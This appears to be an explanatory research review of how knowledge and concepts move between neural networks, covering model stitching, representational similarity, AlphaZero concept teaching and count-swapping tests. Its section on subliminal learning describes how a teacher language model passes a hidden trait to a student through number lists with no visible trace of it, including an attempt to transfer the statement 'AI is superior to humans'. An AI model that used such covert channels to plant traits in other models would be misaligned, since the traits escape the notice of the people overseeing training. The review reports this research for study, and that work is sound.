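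Sorte reports one small test on arithmetic and logic, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 120-million-parameter student and about 1,000 concept vectors. The student reached 87 per cent of the teacher's accuracy, compared with 91 per cent for ordinary distillation on about 150,000 teacher outputs. The paper does not name the models or the benchmarks. There is so far no good evidence that the student learned anything from the packets, because the paper gives no score for the student before the transfer, and the experiment also trained a small extra output layer on synthetic data, which might account for the result.

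### Preferences passed through numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a teacher passes on a trait to a student through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Experimenters tell the teacher in a prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They remove any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, train a student on the rest without the prompt, and ask for its favorite animal. In some cases, the student answers "cat" far more often than it did before training.

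No translator is involved, and the explanation that Cloud and colleagues gave depends on the two models starting from the same weights. Suppose fine-tuning has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$ from that shared start. For whatever inputs the student trains on, let $J$ hold the rates at which the outputs change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, and one small training step on the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own is

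$$\Delta\cdot\left(\eta J^\top J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

So the student never moves against the teacher's change, even if the inputs have nothing to do with cats. When the two models start from different weights, the same weight change would have different effects in each, and this guarantee no longer holds. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models.

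Later work found that a shared start helps greatly but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students on number lists under many settings and counted how many preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

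| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

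All these results were statistically significant, but the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Part of the signal was simply how often each number came first in the teacher's lists. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only these frequencies. In the same-model case, the new lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo.

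The effect also depends on how the student is trained and prompted. Nief and colleagues found that it peaked at intermediate LoRA sizes and vanished with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. At one LoRA size, their Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 12.9 per cent when the system prompt was empty. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that the effect was typically absent with full fine-tuning, and that restricting the weight changes or adding data strengthened it. Tang and colleagues did obtain transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, so LoRA is not required.

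These experiments transfer a preference to a student that already knows what a cat is. More complex content has proved harder to transfer this way. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the prompt-based method produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models and failed for statements such as "AI is superior to humans". Subliminal learning therefore shows that training can transfer a trait between models without any visible mention of it, but not that training can teach a concept the student lacks.

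### A teachability test in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) defined a concept partly by whether it can be taught. They looked for new chess ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and kept a candidate only if a weaker network could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions.

To find candidates, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the hidden states after $t$ moves of the preferred line and a rejected one, the concept vector $v$ is the one with the smallest sum of absolute entries that satisfies

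$$v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \quad\text{for every } t,$$

with some conditions to exclude the trivial answer of zero. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed. They used only positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be advanced ones. Positions whose preferred lines satisfied the inequality became prototypes, or examples of the concept.

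The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each concept, Schut and colleagues chose the latest version that picked the same move as the teacher on fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained it to match the teacher's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested how often it chose the teacher's move on others. As a control, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also tested both students on random positions to separate learning the concept from getting better at chess in general.

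This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. For the concepts shown in the paper, students trained on prototypes improved more on unseen prototypes than on random positions. They also improved more on unseen prototypes than students trained on random positions did. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play. A further check removed the 27.1 per cent of surviving concepts whose vectors AlphaZero's games did not describe consistently better than human games did.

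The design has much of what is needed to show teaching, with an initial deficit, new test positions and a comparison group. But the students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the control students did, so the prototypes may partly have improved their chess in general. Training a student on prototypes of a different concept would be a stricter control. The low initial score shows that the student did not play the right moves, but its hidden states may still have contained the relevant information. The vector was used only to choose the training positions, and the student learned from the teacher's moves. Because the student was an earlier stage of the same network as the teacher, the test provides little evidence about teaching between separately trained networks.

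Schut and colleagues then repeated the procedure with four chess grandmasters. Each solved puzzles from three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles from those concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

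Each percentage rests on only 12 or 16 puzzles. In total, the players solved about 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The study had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions, so some of the gain could come from easier puzzles in the last round or from learning AlphaZero's general style. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but not in a later puzzle from the same concept. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

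### An experiment on joining two models

In an online discussion, one commenter doubted that two transformers could easily share what they had learned if one had trained on text that mentions a fact X but never a fact Y, and the other on the reverse. Another commenter asked whether an English-only model and a Japanese-only model could be joined into a language translator using less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train them, and weakly expected that they could, because a linear map had been enough to connect a frozen image network to a frozen language model. The first commenter replied that there was no way to do it without massive computing.

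The language example would not settle the original question, because an English model and a Japanese model probably both have a concept of a dog. Joining them mainly requires matching concepts they already have, whereas facts X and Y are each missing from one of the models.

A decisive experiment would start with two language models trained from different random weights on text that differs in a controlled way. Model A's text could describe an invented mineral, recognisable by a combination of properties. Model B's text would never mention the mineral but would describe invented machines and the properties each machine's fuel must have. Neither model alone would have the information to predict whether the mineral could run a given machine. Before connecting the models, the experimenter would check that B could not identify the mineral from new descriptions, and would fit the translator on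 text that mentions neither the mineral nor the machines.

The experimenter would test whether the models can be joined by keeping both frozen, feeding A's translated states into B and asking B which machines the mineral would run. Correct answers would show that B can combine its own knowledge with A's while A remains connected. Testing whether B can be taught would involve training B on A's translated states for some descriptions of the mineral, then disconnecting A and discarding the translator. B would then have to identify the mineral from new descriptions and answer the questions about machines.

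Three other copies of B would need the same amount of training on the same descriptions. One would train without a teacher, one with states from a model that had never read about the mineral, and one with A's answers written as text. If the copy without a teacher did as well, the descriptions alone would explain the result. If the copy with the uninformed teacher did as well, A's knowledge of the mineral would not have mattered. If written answers worked as well with the same amount of computation, there would be little reason to translate hidden states.

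The total resources used should include those for fitting the translator and training B, so that the total can be compared with the proposed 1 per cent. The experimenter should also repeat the test with several invented concepts, because a mineral defined by familiar properties may be much easier to teach than a concept that requires B to detect something new in its input.

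## Why a successful connection does not show shared content

Even when one network's states drive another network to correct answers, the conclusion that the two have learned similar things depends on assumptions that can fail. Many stitching studies draw this conclusion.

### From a working hybrid to similar information

The argument for shared content starts from a stitched hybrid that does a task about as well as the receiver alone. It rests on the assumptions that the translator is too simple to have done the task itself and that the receiver's late layers answer correctly only when they get the information they learned to use. If both are true, the translated state must contain that information, and so must the sender's state, because the translator could not have created it.

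Stitching began as a way to test whether networks with different weights capture the same visual information. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) kept the late layers of AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and replaced its early layers with those of other networks. AlexNet alone got 43 per cent of pictures wrong. With two layers replaced, the error was 46 per cent when the new layers came from another ImageNet network and 47 per cent when they came from a network trained to recognise places. With five layers replaced, the errors were 50 and 65 per cent respectively. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the early layers were interchangeable and therefore equivalent, while the later ones were more specific to the task.

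In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) predicted that stitching would fail between networks of the same design that worked very differently inside, but it mostly succeeded. On CIFAR-10, CKA between a network trained with labels and one that learned its features without them ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but joining the two reduced accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. They trusted stitching over CKA because CKA also counts features that later layers ignore. To check that the translator was not learning the task, they tried a sender with random weights, and accuracy fell sharply, especially when they joined the networks at late layers.

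In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) describe the underlying assumption that states able to serve similar purposes in some sense encode similar information. Their results fit this assumption poorly. They joined every ordered pair of 16 small image classifiers at every combination of positions, and accuracy was high whenever the sender's layer came proportionally later than the receiver's. A layer near the end of one network could therefore feed a layer near the start of another, although the two should be doing different work. The researchers suspected that the translator was producing unrealistic states that happened to trigger the right answers, but their test of this was inconclusive.

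### Colour patches read as digits

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested the argument on networks whose training they controlled. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, using ten colours. In one set of pictures every digit had its own colour, so a network could use either the digit or the colour to get the right answer. In other sets the colours and digits were unrelated, and a network had to learn one and ignore the other. They also trained a network on patches of colour with no digits.

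They joined each of these senders to a receiver that had learned digits, and trained the translator on the pictures in which colour and digit agreed. Every hybrid did better than the receiver alone. When the join was near the input, the sender trained on plain patches raised accuracy from 97.8 to 99.9 per cent.

A network trained on colours might still pass on information about shapes that it doesn't use itself, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. The sender had learned from colour patches and the receiver from greyscale digits, and they trained and tested the translator only on colour patches. Each colour was labelled with a number, and the hybrid was correct if the receiver named that number. Its accuracy was 100 per cent at every position, compared with 99.0 per cent for the receiver on digits. The two networks were therefore fully compatible by the usual standard, although the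 sender had never processed a digit.

The two percentages come from different tasks, and telling ten flat colours apart is the easier one. An untrained sender also reached 100 per cent on the colours, because they stay distinct after passing through random layers. The check that Bansal and colleagues used can therefore give different results for the same kind of translator, depending on the pictures.

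Smith and colleagues then removed the sender. They chose a random point in the receiver's input space for each class, made thousands of noisy copies of it and trained a translator on these copies. These clusters of noise were also fully compatible with the digit receiver.

In another test they joined a network to itself but moved every label up by one, so that the correct answer for a picture of a 7 was "8". The hybrid's accuracy matched the original network's when the join was at later positions. The sender's state for a 7 contained whatever the network uses to recognise a 7, and the translator made the same network treat it as an 8.

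### Ten clusters and ten places to put them

A translator only has to move each of the sender's clusters to a place that the receiver already treats as a separate class. Two classes are enough to show this. Suppose the receiver's state has one coordinate for roundness and one for straightness. Pictures of 0 give (3, 0), pictures of 1 give (0, 3), and the receiver answers "0" when the first number is larger. The sender's state is a single number $x$, which is 1 for red and −1 for green. The translator

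$$T(x) = (1.5 + 1.5x,\; 1.5 - 1.5x)$$

sends red to (3, 0) and green to (0, 3). The hybrid answers "0" for every red picture and "1" for every green one. If the labels happen to be the other way round, changing the sign of $x$ gives a translator that is just as accurate. Both hybrids score 100 per cent, so the score can't show that red corresponds to 0.

The same holds for more classes. Let $c_1,\dots,c_k$ be the centres of the sender's clusters. Unless the centres all fit into fewer than $k-1$ dimensions, then for any targets $t_1,\dots,t_k$ there are a matrix $W$ and a shift $b$ with

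$$Wc_i + b = t_i \quad\text{for every } i.$$

An unrestricted linear translator with a shift can assign ten colours to ten digits in any of the 3,628,800 possible ways, because ten clusters need only nine dimensions and hidden layers usually have far more. The translators in these experiments had less freedom, because they applied the same matrix at every position in the picture, but they evidently had enough.

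The argument works only for tight clusters, because the translator also moves the points scattered around each centre. Smith and colleagues tested this by widening the clusters of noise. As the spread rose from 0.5 to 1.0, accuracy with a digit receiver fell from 99.7 to 96.0 per cent, below the 98 per cent the receiver scored on digits.

A translator can match clusters to labels in this way only for classes in its fitting data, so experiments that test it on other classes avoid the problem. In the experiment that replaced "Germany" with "France", Cheng and colleagues fitted a rotation without using the answers and tested it on subjects they had left out of the fit, so an arbitrary assignment of clusters could not have produced the right capitals.

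### Bird song, textures and noise

Smith and colleagues repeated the tests on larger networks. One receiver had learned to identify ten birds from pictures of their recorded songs, and its sender was an ImageNet network that processed photographs from ten classes. Other tests used Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with misleading textures, which forces a network to rely on shape. Every hybrid had to classify the sender's kind of input. The last column gives the accuracy a hybrid had to match, usually the receiver's accuracy on its own task.

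| Sender → receiver | Join before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before last layer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → bird song | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

The bird-song result is the least informative of the successes. The hybrid beat the baseline only when the join came just before the receiver's last layer, which is linear. At that point the hybrid is a linear probe on the sender, and a receiver with a random last layer would normally have done as well. The noise result is stronger evidence because much of the ImageNet network ran after the join at block 3.

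Contrary to what Bansal and colleagues suggested, a hybrid that outperforms its receiver is also poor evidence that the sender's states are better. On pictures where colour and digit agreed, the colour-patch network improved the digit network, but the digit network also raised the colour-patch network's accuracy from 68.6 to 98.5 per cent. By that reasoning, each network's states would be better than the other's, which is impossible. Even joining the digit network to itself raised its accuracy from 97.8 to 99.5 per cent, so the translator itself was improving accuracy.

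### States the receiver never forms

In the red and green example, the translated states are ones that the receiver produces itself. Training a translator on task loss gives it a reason to go further. If the receiver's score for "0" is the first coordinate minus the second, the usual penalty for a red picture is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(y_1 - y_2)}\right).$$

At (3, 0) this is 0.049. At (10, −10) it is about two billionths, although no picture of a digit would produce that state. Training keeps pushing the states outwards unless something stops it.

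The colour experiment probably produced strange states for another reason. A flat patch gives almost the same numbers at every position in an early layer, and the translator treats every position the same way. The digit receiver therefore got states with no strokes in them, yet it still output the "right" digit every time.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, measured how common such states are. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the states produced by ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from those produced by unrelated images. In most cases, the detectors could almost perfectly distinguish the receiver's own states from those produced by translators trained on task loss, even when the hybrid was accurate. States outside the range that the receiver normally produces are called out-of-distribution states.

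They also tested whether stitching would rate each layer of a network as more similar to itself than to any other layer in the same network. CKA and the other measures of geometry always did. Stitching trained on task loss did so for only 64 per cent of layers in ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and 24 per cent in a small vision transformer. Training started from a translator fitted to match the states directly. When a layer is joined to itself, this translator leaves the state unchanged, which is a perfect solution. Training on task loss then moved many of the translators away from it.

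Balogh and Jelasity recommend fitting the translator to match the receiver's states instead of minimising task loss. Translators fitted this way passed the self-comparison for every layer, and when they gave high accuracy, the detectors classified the states they produced as normal. Matching states would also prevent the colour-patch result, because the translator would have to reproduce whatever state the digit network forms for a plain red patch, regardless of the label.

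But matching states doesn't show shared content when two cues always occur together. If every 0 in the example is red and every 1 is green, $T$ reproduces the receiver's states exactly, even though one network detects colour and the other detects shape.

### Testing with pictures the sender cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, address this case by checking what the sender ignores. Their method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the sender's state at the join is almost the same as for a real picture $x$. If $f$ stands for the sender's early layers, the new picture $x'$ has to satisfy

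$$\frac{\lVert f(x') - f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert} \le \rho$$

for some small $\rho$. They train the translator on the new pictures, using the receiver's own response to each as the target, and then test the hybrid on real ones.

The hybrid can't distinguish $x'$ from $x$, so its answer to $x$ will be close to the receiver's answer to $x'$. It agrees with the receiver on real pictures only if the receiver also gives similar answers to $x'$ and $x$. A sender that detects only colour fails this test. The new picture for a red 0 might be a red blur, and the one for a green 1 a green blur. If the receiver's state is (1, 1) for both blurs, the best translator maps red and green to the same point, and the hybrid gives the same answer to a red 0 and a green 1.

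Athanasiadis and colleagues connected four senders to one receiver trained on CIFAR-10: the receiver itself, a copy trained from a different random start, a network that had learned its features without labels, and a network trained on pictures with added pixels whose colour indicated the class. The last sender classified normal pictures only slightly better than chance. Ordinary stitching still produced high agreement between this sender and the receiver in deep layers, even when the translator was trained to match states. With the new method, this sender's agreement fell to chance, and the other senders' agreement fell more steeply the more their training differed from the receiver's.

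They also added coloured pixels that were new to both networks. Ordinary translators learned to use these pixels, while the new ones mostly did not. But the method doesn't help when a translator is trained only on correct labels. The new picture has the same label as the real one and produces almost the same sender state, so the translator learns what it would have learned without the method.

The test therefore detects a sender that has discarded information the receiver uses. It is less informative about a sender that discards nothing, because $x'$ is then nearly identical to $x$ and the test reduces to ordinary stitching. Such a sender may pass without using the receiver's concepts in any of its own decisions.

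A low score is also hard to interpret, because the new pictures start as noise and may not resemble anything either network saw in training. Two networks could rely on the same cues in photographs and still respond differently to these pictures. This may be why networks trained to withstand adversarial attacks (tiny changes made to a picture to cause mistakes) matched one another better than ordinary networks did. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of true similarity to check their scores against.

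So far the method covers only image classifiers. Language models would be harder, since text can't change gradually the way pixels can. Nikolaou and colleagues also found that different prompts almost never give exactly the same final state, so the result would depend heavily on the choice of $\rho$.

### Stitching large vision models

Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, address the other weak assumption, that the translator is too simple to solve the task itself. They used a small two-layer network as the translator to join large vision models trained in different ways, including DINOv2 and SigLIP2, the latter trained on images with text. The joined models had to classify satellite images. As a control, they inserted the same kind of translator into each model on its own and trained it in the same way.

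| Sender → receiver | Join at layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → DINOv2 | 41.5% | 59.7% | 69.9% |
| SigLIP2 → SigLIP2 | 50.5% | 62.0% | 68.9% |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | 59.8% | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | 53.8% | 69.6% | 72.2% |

Both hybrids did better than both controls at every position in the table, so the translator's own learning does not fully explain their accuracy. These controls are more useful than an untrained sender because they show how much the translator can add to each working model.

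The comparison does not show that the models share content. Mai and colleagues attribute the gain to the models' complementary strengths, which means the hybrid benefited from differences between them. The last stage of training also used the satellite labels, so the translator could move clusters to where the receiver separated them best.

A smaller experiment avoids this problem. Mai and colleagues fitted translators on 1.1 million unlabelled general images to reproduce the receiver's final states, then trained a linear probe on the hybrid's output for each task. From DINOv2 to SigLIP2, accuracy on satellite images was 53.8 per cent, compared with 54.7 per cent for a translator fitted on satellite images. On photographs of species, the figures were 77.5 and 77.3 per cent. An assignment fitted without labels can't be tailored to a task's labels, so a translator that works for several tasks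 is better evidence that the two spaces correspond. However, the join was at layer 22 of 24, and the new probe could have relied largely on information straight from the sender.

### When the connection fails

A failed hybrid shows only that one training procedure did not find a good translator of one kind. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) joined image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Translators fitted by least squares ruined accuracy at several layers, but translators trained on task loss gave nearly perfect accuracy at the same layers for one of the designs. Training was most reliable when it started from the least-squares solution, since a poor start can leave it stuck. When Smith and colleagues joined clustered noise to one difficult network, accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 per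 cent depending on the translator's random start.

Balogh and Jelasity consider a failure under task loss to be good evidence that two networks differ, because training could use any mapping that lowered the loss. Results for large models count against this. Mai and colleagues connected DINOv2 to SigLIP2 at layer 2 and reached only 25.1 per cent accuracy using task loss alone. Only the translator was trained, and the training signal had to pass back through more than twenty frozen layers to reach it. When they first trained the translator to reproduce SigLIP2's final states and then used task loss, accuracy rose to 51.7 per cent. A linear translator trained in the same two stages reached only 26.1 per cent, so the choice of map mattered as much as the training.

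The sender may also be too weak. The network trained on Stylized ImageNet classified only 56 per cent of stylized images correctly, which may be why the ImageNet receiver could not reach 76 per cent accuracy with it as the sender. Hybrids with CLIP as the sender performed worse than the stronger models that received its states, while hybrids with CLIP as the receiver did well. Before attributing a failure to a mismatch between two networks, an experimenter should check that a probe can read the needed information from the sender's states and that the same training procedure succeeds when it connects the receiver to itself.

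## Testing whether the receiver understands the concept

Even if a connection succeeds and passes the usual checks, someone still has to decide what the receiver must be able to do to count as having the sender's concept. Both researchers and philosophers have disagreed about whether a principled criterion exists.

### Agreement on shared data

In an online discussion of the language model GPT-3, one participant hoped to find a concept inside one model, work out which pattern in the world it represents, and find the same pattern inside a newer model. Another proposed a shortcut in which the first model generates data containing the concept, the experimenter feeds the data to the second model, and whatever becomes active there corresponds to the concept. If no single neuron matches, a separate model can learn to identify the concept from the second model's states.

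The first participant objected that nobody has a criterion for judging this separate model, and that an experimenter who made one up would have no reliable way to know in advance whether it works for a particular problem. The second participant thought the criterion was simple. If one coordinate in the old model tracks how likely a picture is to contain a dog, the separate model should output the same number for the same picture. Any loss function minimized by perfect agreement will do. The old model can generate unlimited training data, and people can examine cases where the two models disagree. The second participant conceded that this was "hacky" but expected it to be a good approach.

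The first participant in the exchange also gave a reason to distrust agreement. A powerful enough model predicts the labels better by learning "whatever the labelling process labels 'koala'" than by learning "koala", and these two concepts differ only where the labels are wrong.

The same problem arises when one network supplies the labels for another. Suppose the old network's dog feature responds to every dog and also to one wolf in ten. A new network that separates dogs from wolves correctly will score lower on agreement than one that counts those wolves as dogs. Agreement alone can't distinguish an improvement from a mistake, so someone has to judge the disagreements by a standard independent of both networks.

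### Can two spaces share a concept?

Philosophers had already debated a similar problem. Paul Churchland held that states closer together in a network's latent space are more similar in meaning, so a concept's content depends on its position in that space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that two concepts can have the same position only if they are in the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions have the same meanings. To tell whether two people share a concept, we would first have to know whether they share the concepts that define the dimensions, which is the same problem.

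Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that matching the dimensions is unnecessary. In their view, points in two spaces represent the same things if the distances among them follow the same pattern. They ran the same $m$ inputs through two networks, computed all $m(m-1)/2$ distances between hidden states in each, and correlated the two lists. This is the idea behind representational similarity analysis (RSA), now a common method for comparing brains and networks.

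Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with three hidden units to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways to imitate species with different senses. Three encodings represented the light intensity at 12 wavelengths, one as fractions, one as binary digits and one as bumps of activity across several input units. The fourth used only the sample's number in a list sorted by colour.

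Distances in networks with the same encoding but different random starts correlated above 0.87. The correlations were above 0.8 between the three light-based encodings and somewhat lower between those encodings and the list numbers. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 hidden units had an average correlation of 0.93 when they used the same encoding. But the correlation was only about 0.3 between networks that received light intensities and those that received list numbers. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this low correlation to shorter training.

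The correlations across encodings are weaker evidence than they look. The fractions and the bumps already correlated at nearly 1 before any training, so the rise from about 0.6 for the binary digits is the more informative result. The shared task could also produce high correlations by itself. Suppose each network forms five tight, equally large clusters, and let $v$ be the standard deviation of the gaps between clusters divided by their average. About a fifth of all pairs are then within a cluster, at a distance near zero. Even if the gaps in one network are unrelated to those in the other, the expected correlation is about

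$$r = \frac{0.16}{0.16 + 0.8\,v^2},$$

which is 0.83 when $v$ is 0.2. A correlation of this size could therefore mean only that both networks group the samples by colour, as their training required. It would not show that both place green closer to blue than to red.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, answered that comparing distances in this way may show how brains with different numbers of neurons can be in similar states, but not how minds with different beliefs can share a concept. Their reason was that the dimensions of a hidden layer are neurons, while the dimensions of a space of meanings are properties that a thinker attributes to things.

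In one of Fodor and Lepore's examples, two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also considers rocks to be highly animate. Their rock concepts match on every dimension they share, yet it seems wrong to call the concepts similar. Fodor and Lepore also argue that similarity can't replace identity in a theory of meaning. For example, being in a coma is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma.

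The distance method can detect the disagreement about rocks. Suppose the first person places a rock at (5, 5) for hardness and weight, a brick at (5, 4) and a tortoise at (4, 5), so the rock is 1 unit from each of the others. If the second person adds a third coordinate for animacy, with 5 for the rock and the tortoise and 0 for the brick, the rock is still 1 unit from the tortoise but 5.1 units from the brick. The method would miss the difference only if the test items did not vary in animacy.

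However, Fodor and Lepore are right that a degree of similarity does not settle whether the two people share the concept. The method gives a similarity score, but no threshold for deciding that a concept is shared and no reason to weight animacy more or less than hardness. Two systems can also produce similar patterns of distances through different processing. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how RSA can lead researchers to incorrect conclusions about mechanism. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* argues that the field has too many competing measures and is still looking for an answer to what makes two neural systems alike.

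### Five tests and how to pass them without understanding

Even without an agreed definition, an experimenter can rank tests by how much they demand of the receiver. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Test | How a receiver could pass without understanding |
|---|---|
| A probe can read the concept from the receiver's states | The information is present, but the receiver never uses it |
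| Both networks apply the concept to the same familiar cases | The receiver uses another cue that usually accompanies the concept |
| Both networks agree on unfamiliar cases | Both use the same wrong cue, or the new cases don't separate the right rule from the wrong one |
| Changing the translated state changes the right consequences and no others | The translator has learned which state triggers each answer |
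| The receiver combines the concept with others in a new task | The receiver has met the combination before, or the sender's state already contains the answer |

A probe's success depends partly on the probe. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make this explicit with a measure that depends on which predictors an experimenter allows:

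$$\text{usable information} = L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}$$

Here $L_{\text{without}}$ is the lowest average loss that any of these predictors can reach without the network's state, and $L_{\text{with}}$ is the lowest with it. In the earlier example with two lamps, a state that records each lamp separately gives a linear probe no usable information about whether exactly one lamp is on, but it gives a small network with a hidden layer one bit. A probe result therefore supports a claim about the receiver only if the receiver's later layers can compute whatever the probe computes.

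Measures of agreement on familiar cases must account for how common the concept is. If ambulances appear in 5 per cent of pictures, a receiver that never detects one still agrees with a perfect sender 95 per cent of the time. The experimenter should therefore score pictures with and without ambulances separately. Even then, a receiver that detects flashing lights may agree with a sender that detects ambulances if the pictures show only ordinary cars and ambulances with their lights flashing.

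Unfamiliar cases can show whether the receiver recognizes ambulances or only their lights. If it relies on the lights, it will miss a parked ambulance with its lights off and mistake a fire engine with its lights on for an ambulance. But if the sender also relies on the lights, both networks will mislabel the fire engine, and comparing their answers won't reveal the error.

How many cases are enough? Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a condition. They describe each way of interpreting a concept as a function $f$ that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, with $f^*$ as the correct one. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of interpretations that a test-taker might have. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which

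$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^* \qquad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal F .$$

Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku. A few questions are enough to reveal this because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. A network may misunderstand them in ways that no person would, so an exam that works well for people may miss the network's mistakes.

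This partly answers the second participant in the online exchange, who asked for a criterion. A finite test can establish that a receiver has the right concept, but only relative to a list of possible misunderstandings, and nobody has a complete list for neural networks. For each misunderstanding on the list, the test needs a case where that misunderstanding and the correct concept give different answers.

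### Changing a count inside a network

A receiver that has the concept "France" should be able to use it to answer several different questions. If a translated state for "France" replaces the receiver's state for "Germany", its answers about the capital and language should change to Paris and French, while its answers about the currency and continent should stay the same. A vector that only disrupts the network might change all four answers. The test questions must also differ from those used to fit the translator, to rule out that it has just learned which state triggers each answer.

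In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) built a test of this kind that works in both directions, mostly using small networks that count. In the main task, a network reads between 1 and 20 items and a trigger, then has to output the same number of response tokens and stop. Suppose one network has read three items and another has read five. If both store the count in a compatible way, copying the count from the second to the first should make the first output five response tokens.

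The method replaces only part of the state. Each network gets its own matrix $Q$, a rotation or reflection multiplied by a scale, which should move the count into the first few coordinates. If $D$ keeps those coordinates and sets the others to zero, the new state is

$$h' = Q_1^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q_1h_1 + D\,Q_2h_2\big)$$

where $h_1$ is the state of the network that receives the count and $h_2$ is the state of the network that supplies it. For example, if the rotated states are (3, 8) and (5, 2), and the first coordinate holds the count, the swap gives (5, 8). The method then rotates this back into the first network's coordinates, and the network continues from there.

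Training adjusts the two matrices while both networks stay frozen. The swaps run in both directions between the networks, and also between different inputs to the same network. Grant measures how often the outputs are right on new swaps in each of these directions and uses the lowest result as the score.

Grant's method is a stricter test than stitching because it includes swaps within one network. Suppose a coordinate of the sender's state tracks the count, but the sender doesn't use that coordinate to compute its answer. A stitching map can still read the coordinate and pass the count to the receiver. In Grant's method, copying the coordinate from one of the sender's states to another would not change the sender's answer, so the swap would fail.

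Stitching also replaces the receiver's whole state, so it needs only one workable state per answer, which is why clusters of noise could drive a digit classifier. Grant's method, Model Alignment Search, replaces only part of the state, and that part has to work with the rest. For two recurrent networks (networks that update a running state after each token), stitching was nearly perfect even with a map restricted to two dimensions, while Model Alignment Search needed about four of the 128 dimensions.

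The swaps worked between recurrent networks with different random initializations, but not between recurrent networks and transformers. This was despite the hidden states of the two designs scoring as fairly similar on CKA and RSA. Earlier work found that transformers recompute the count at every step instead of storing it in a running state. Changing the state at one step therefore doesn't have the same lasting effect as in a recurrent network.

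Grant also compared recurrent networks that had learned different number tasks, such as giving the remainder after division by 4 or rounding to the nearest multiple of 3. Swapping the count worked well within each network but less well between networks trained on different tasks. This suggests that the networks represented numbers differently, though some of the gap may arise because the map between them was limited to a rotation and a scale. If one network spaces its counts evenly and another bunches the larger ones together, no rotation and scaling can align them, even if both networks use the counts in the same way.

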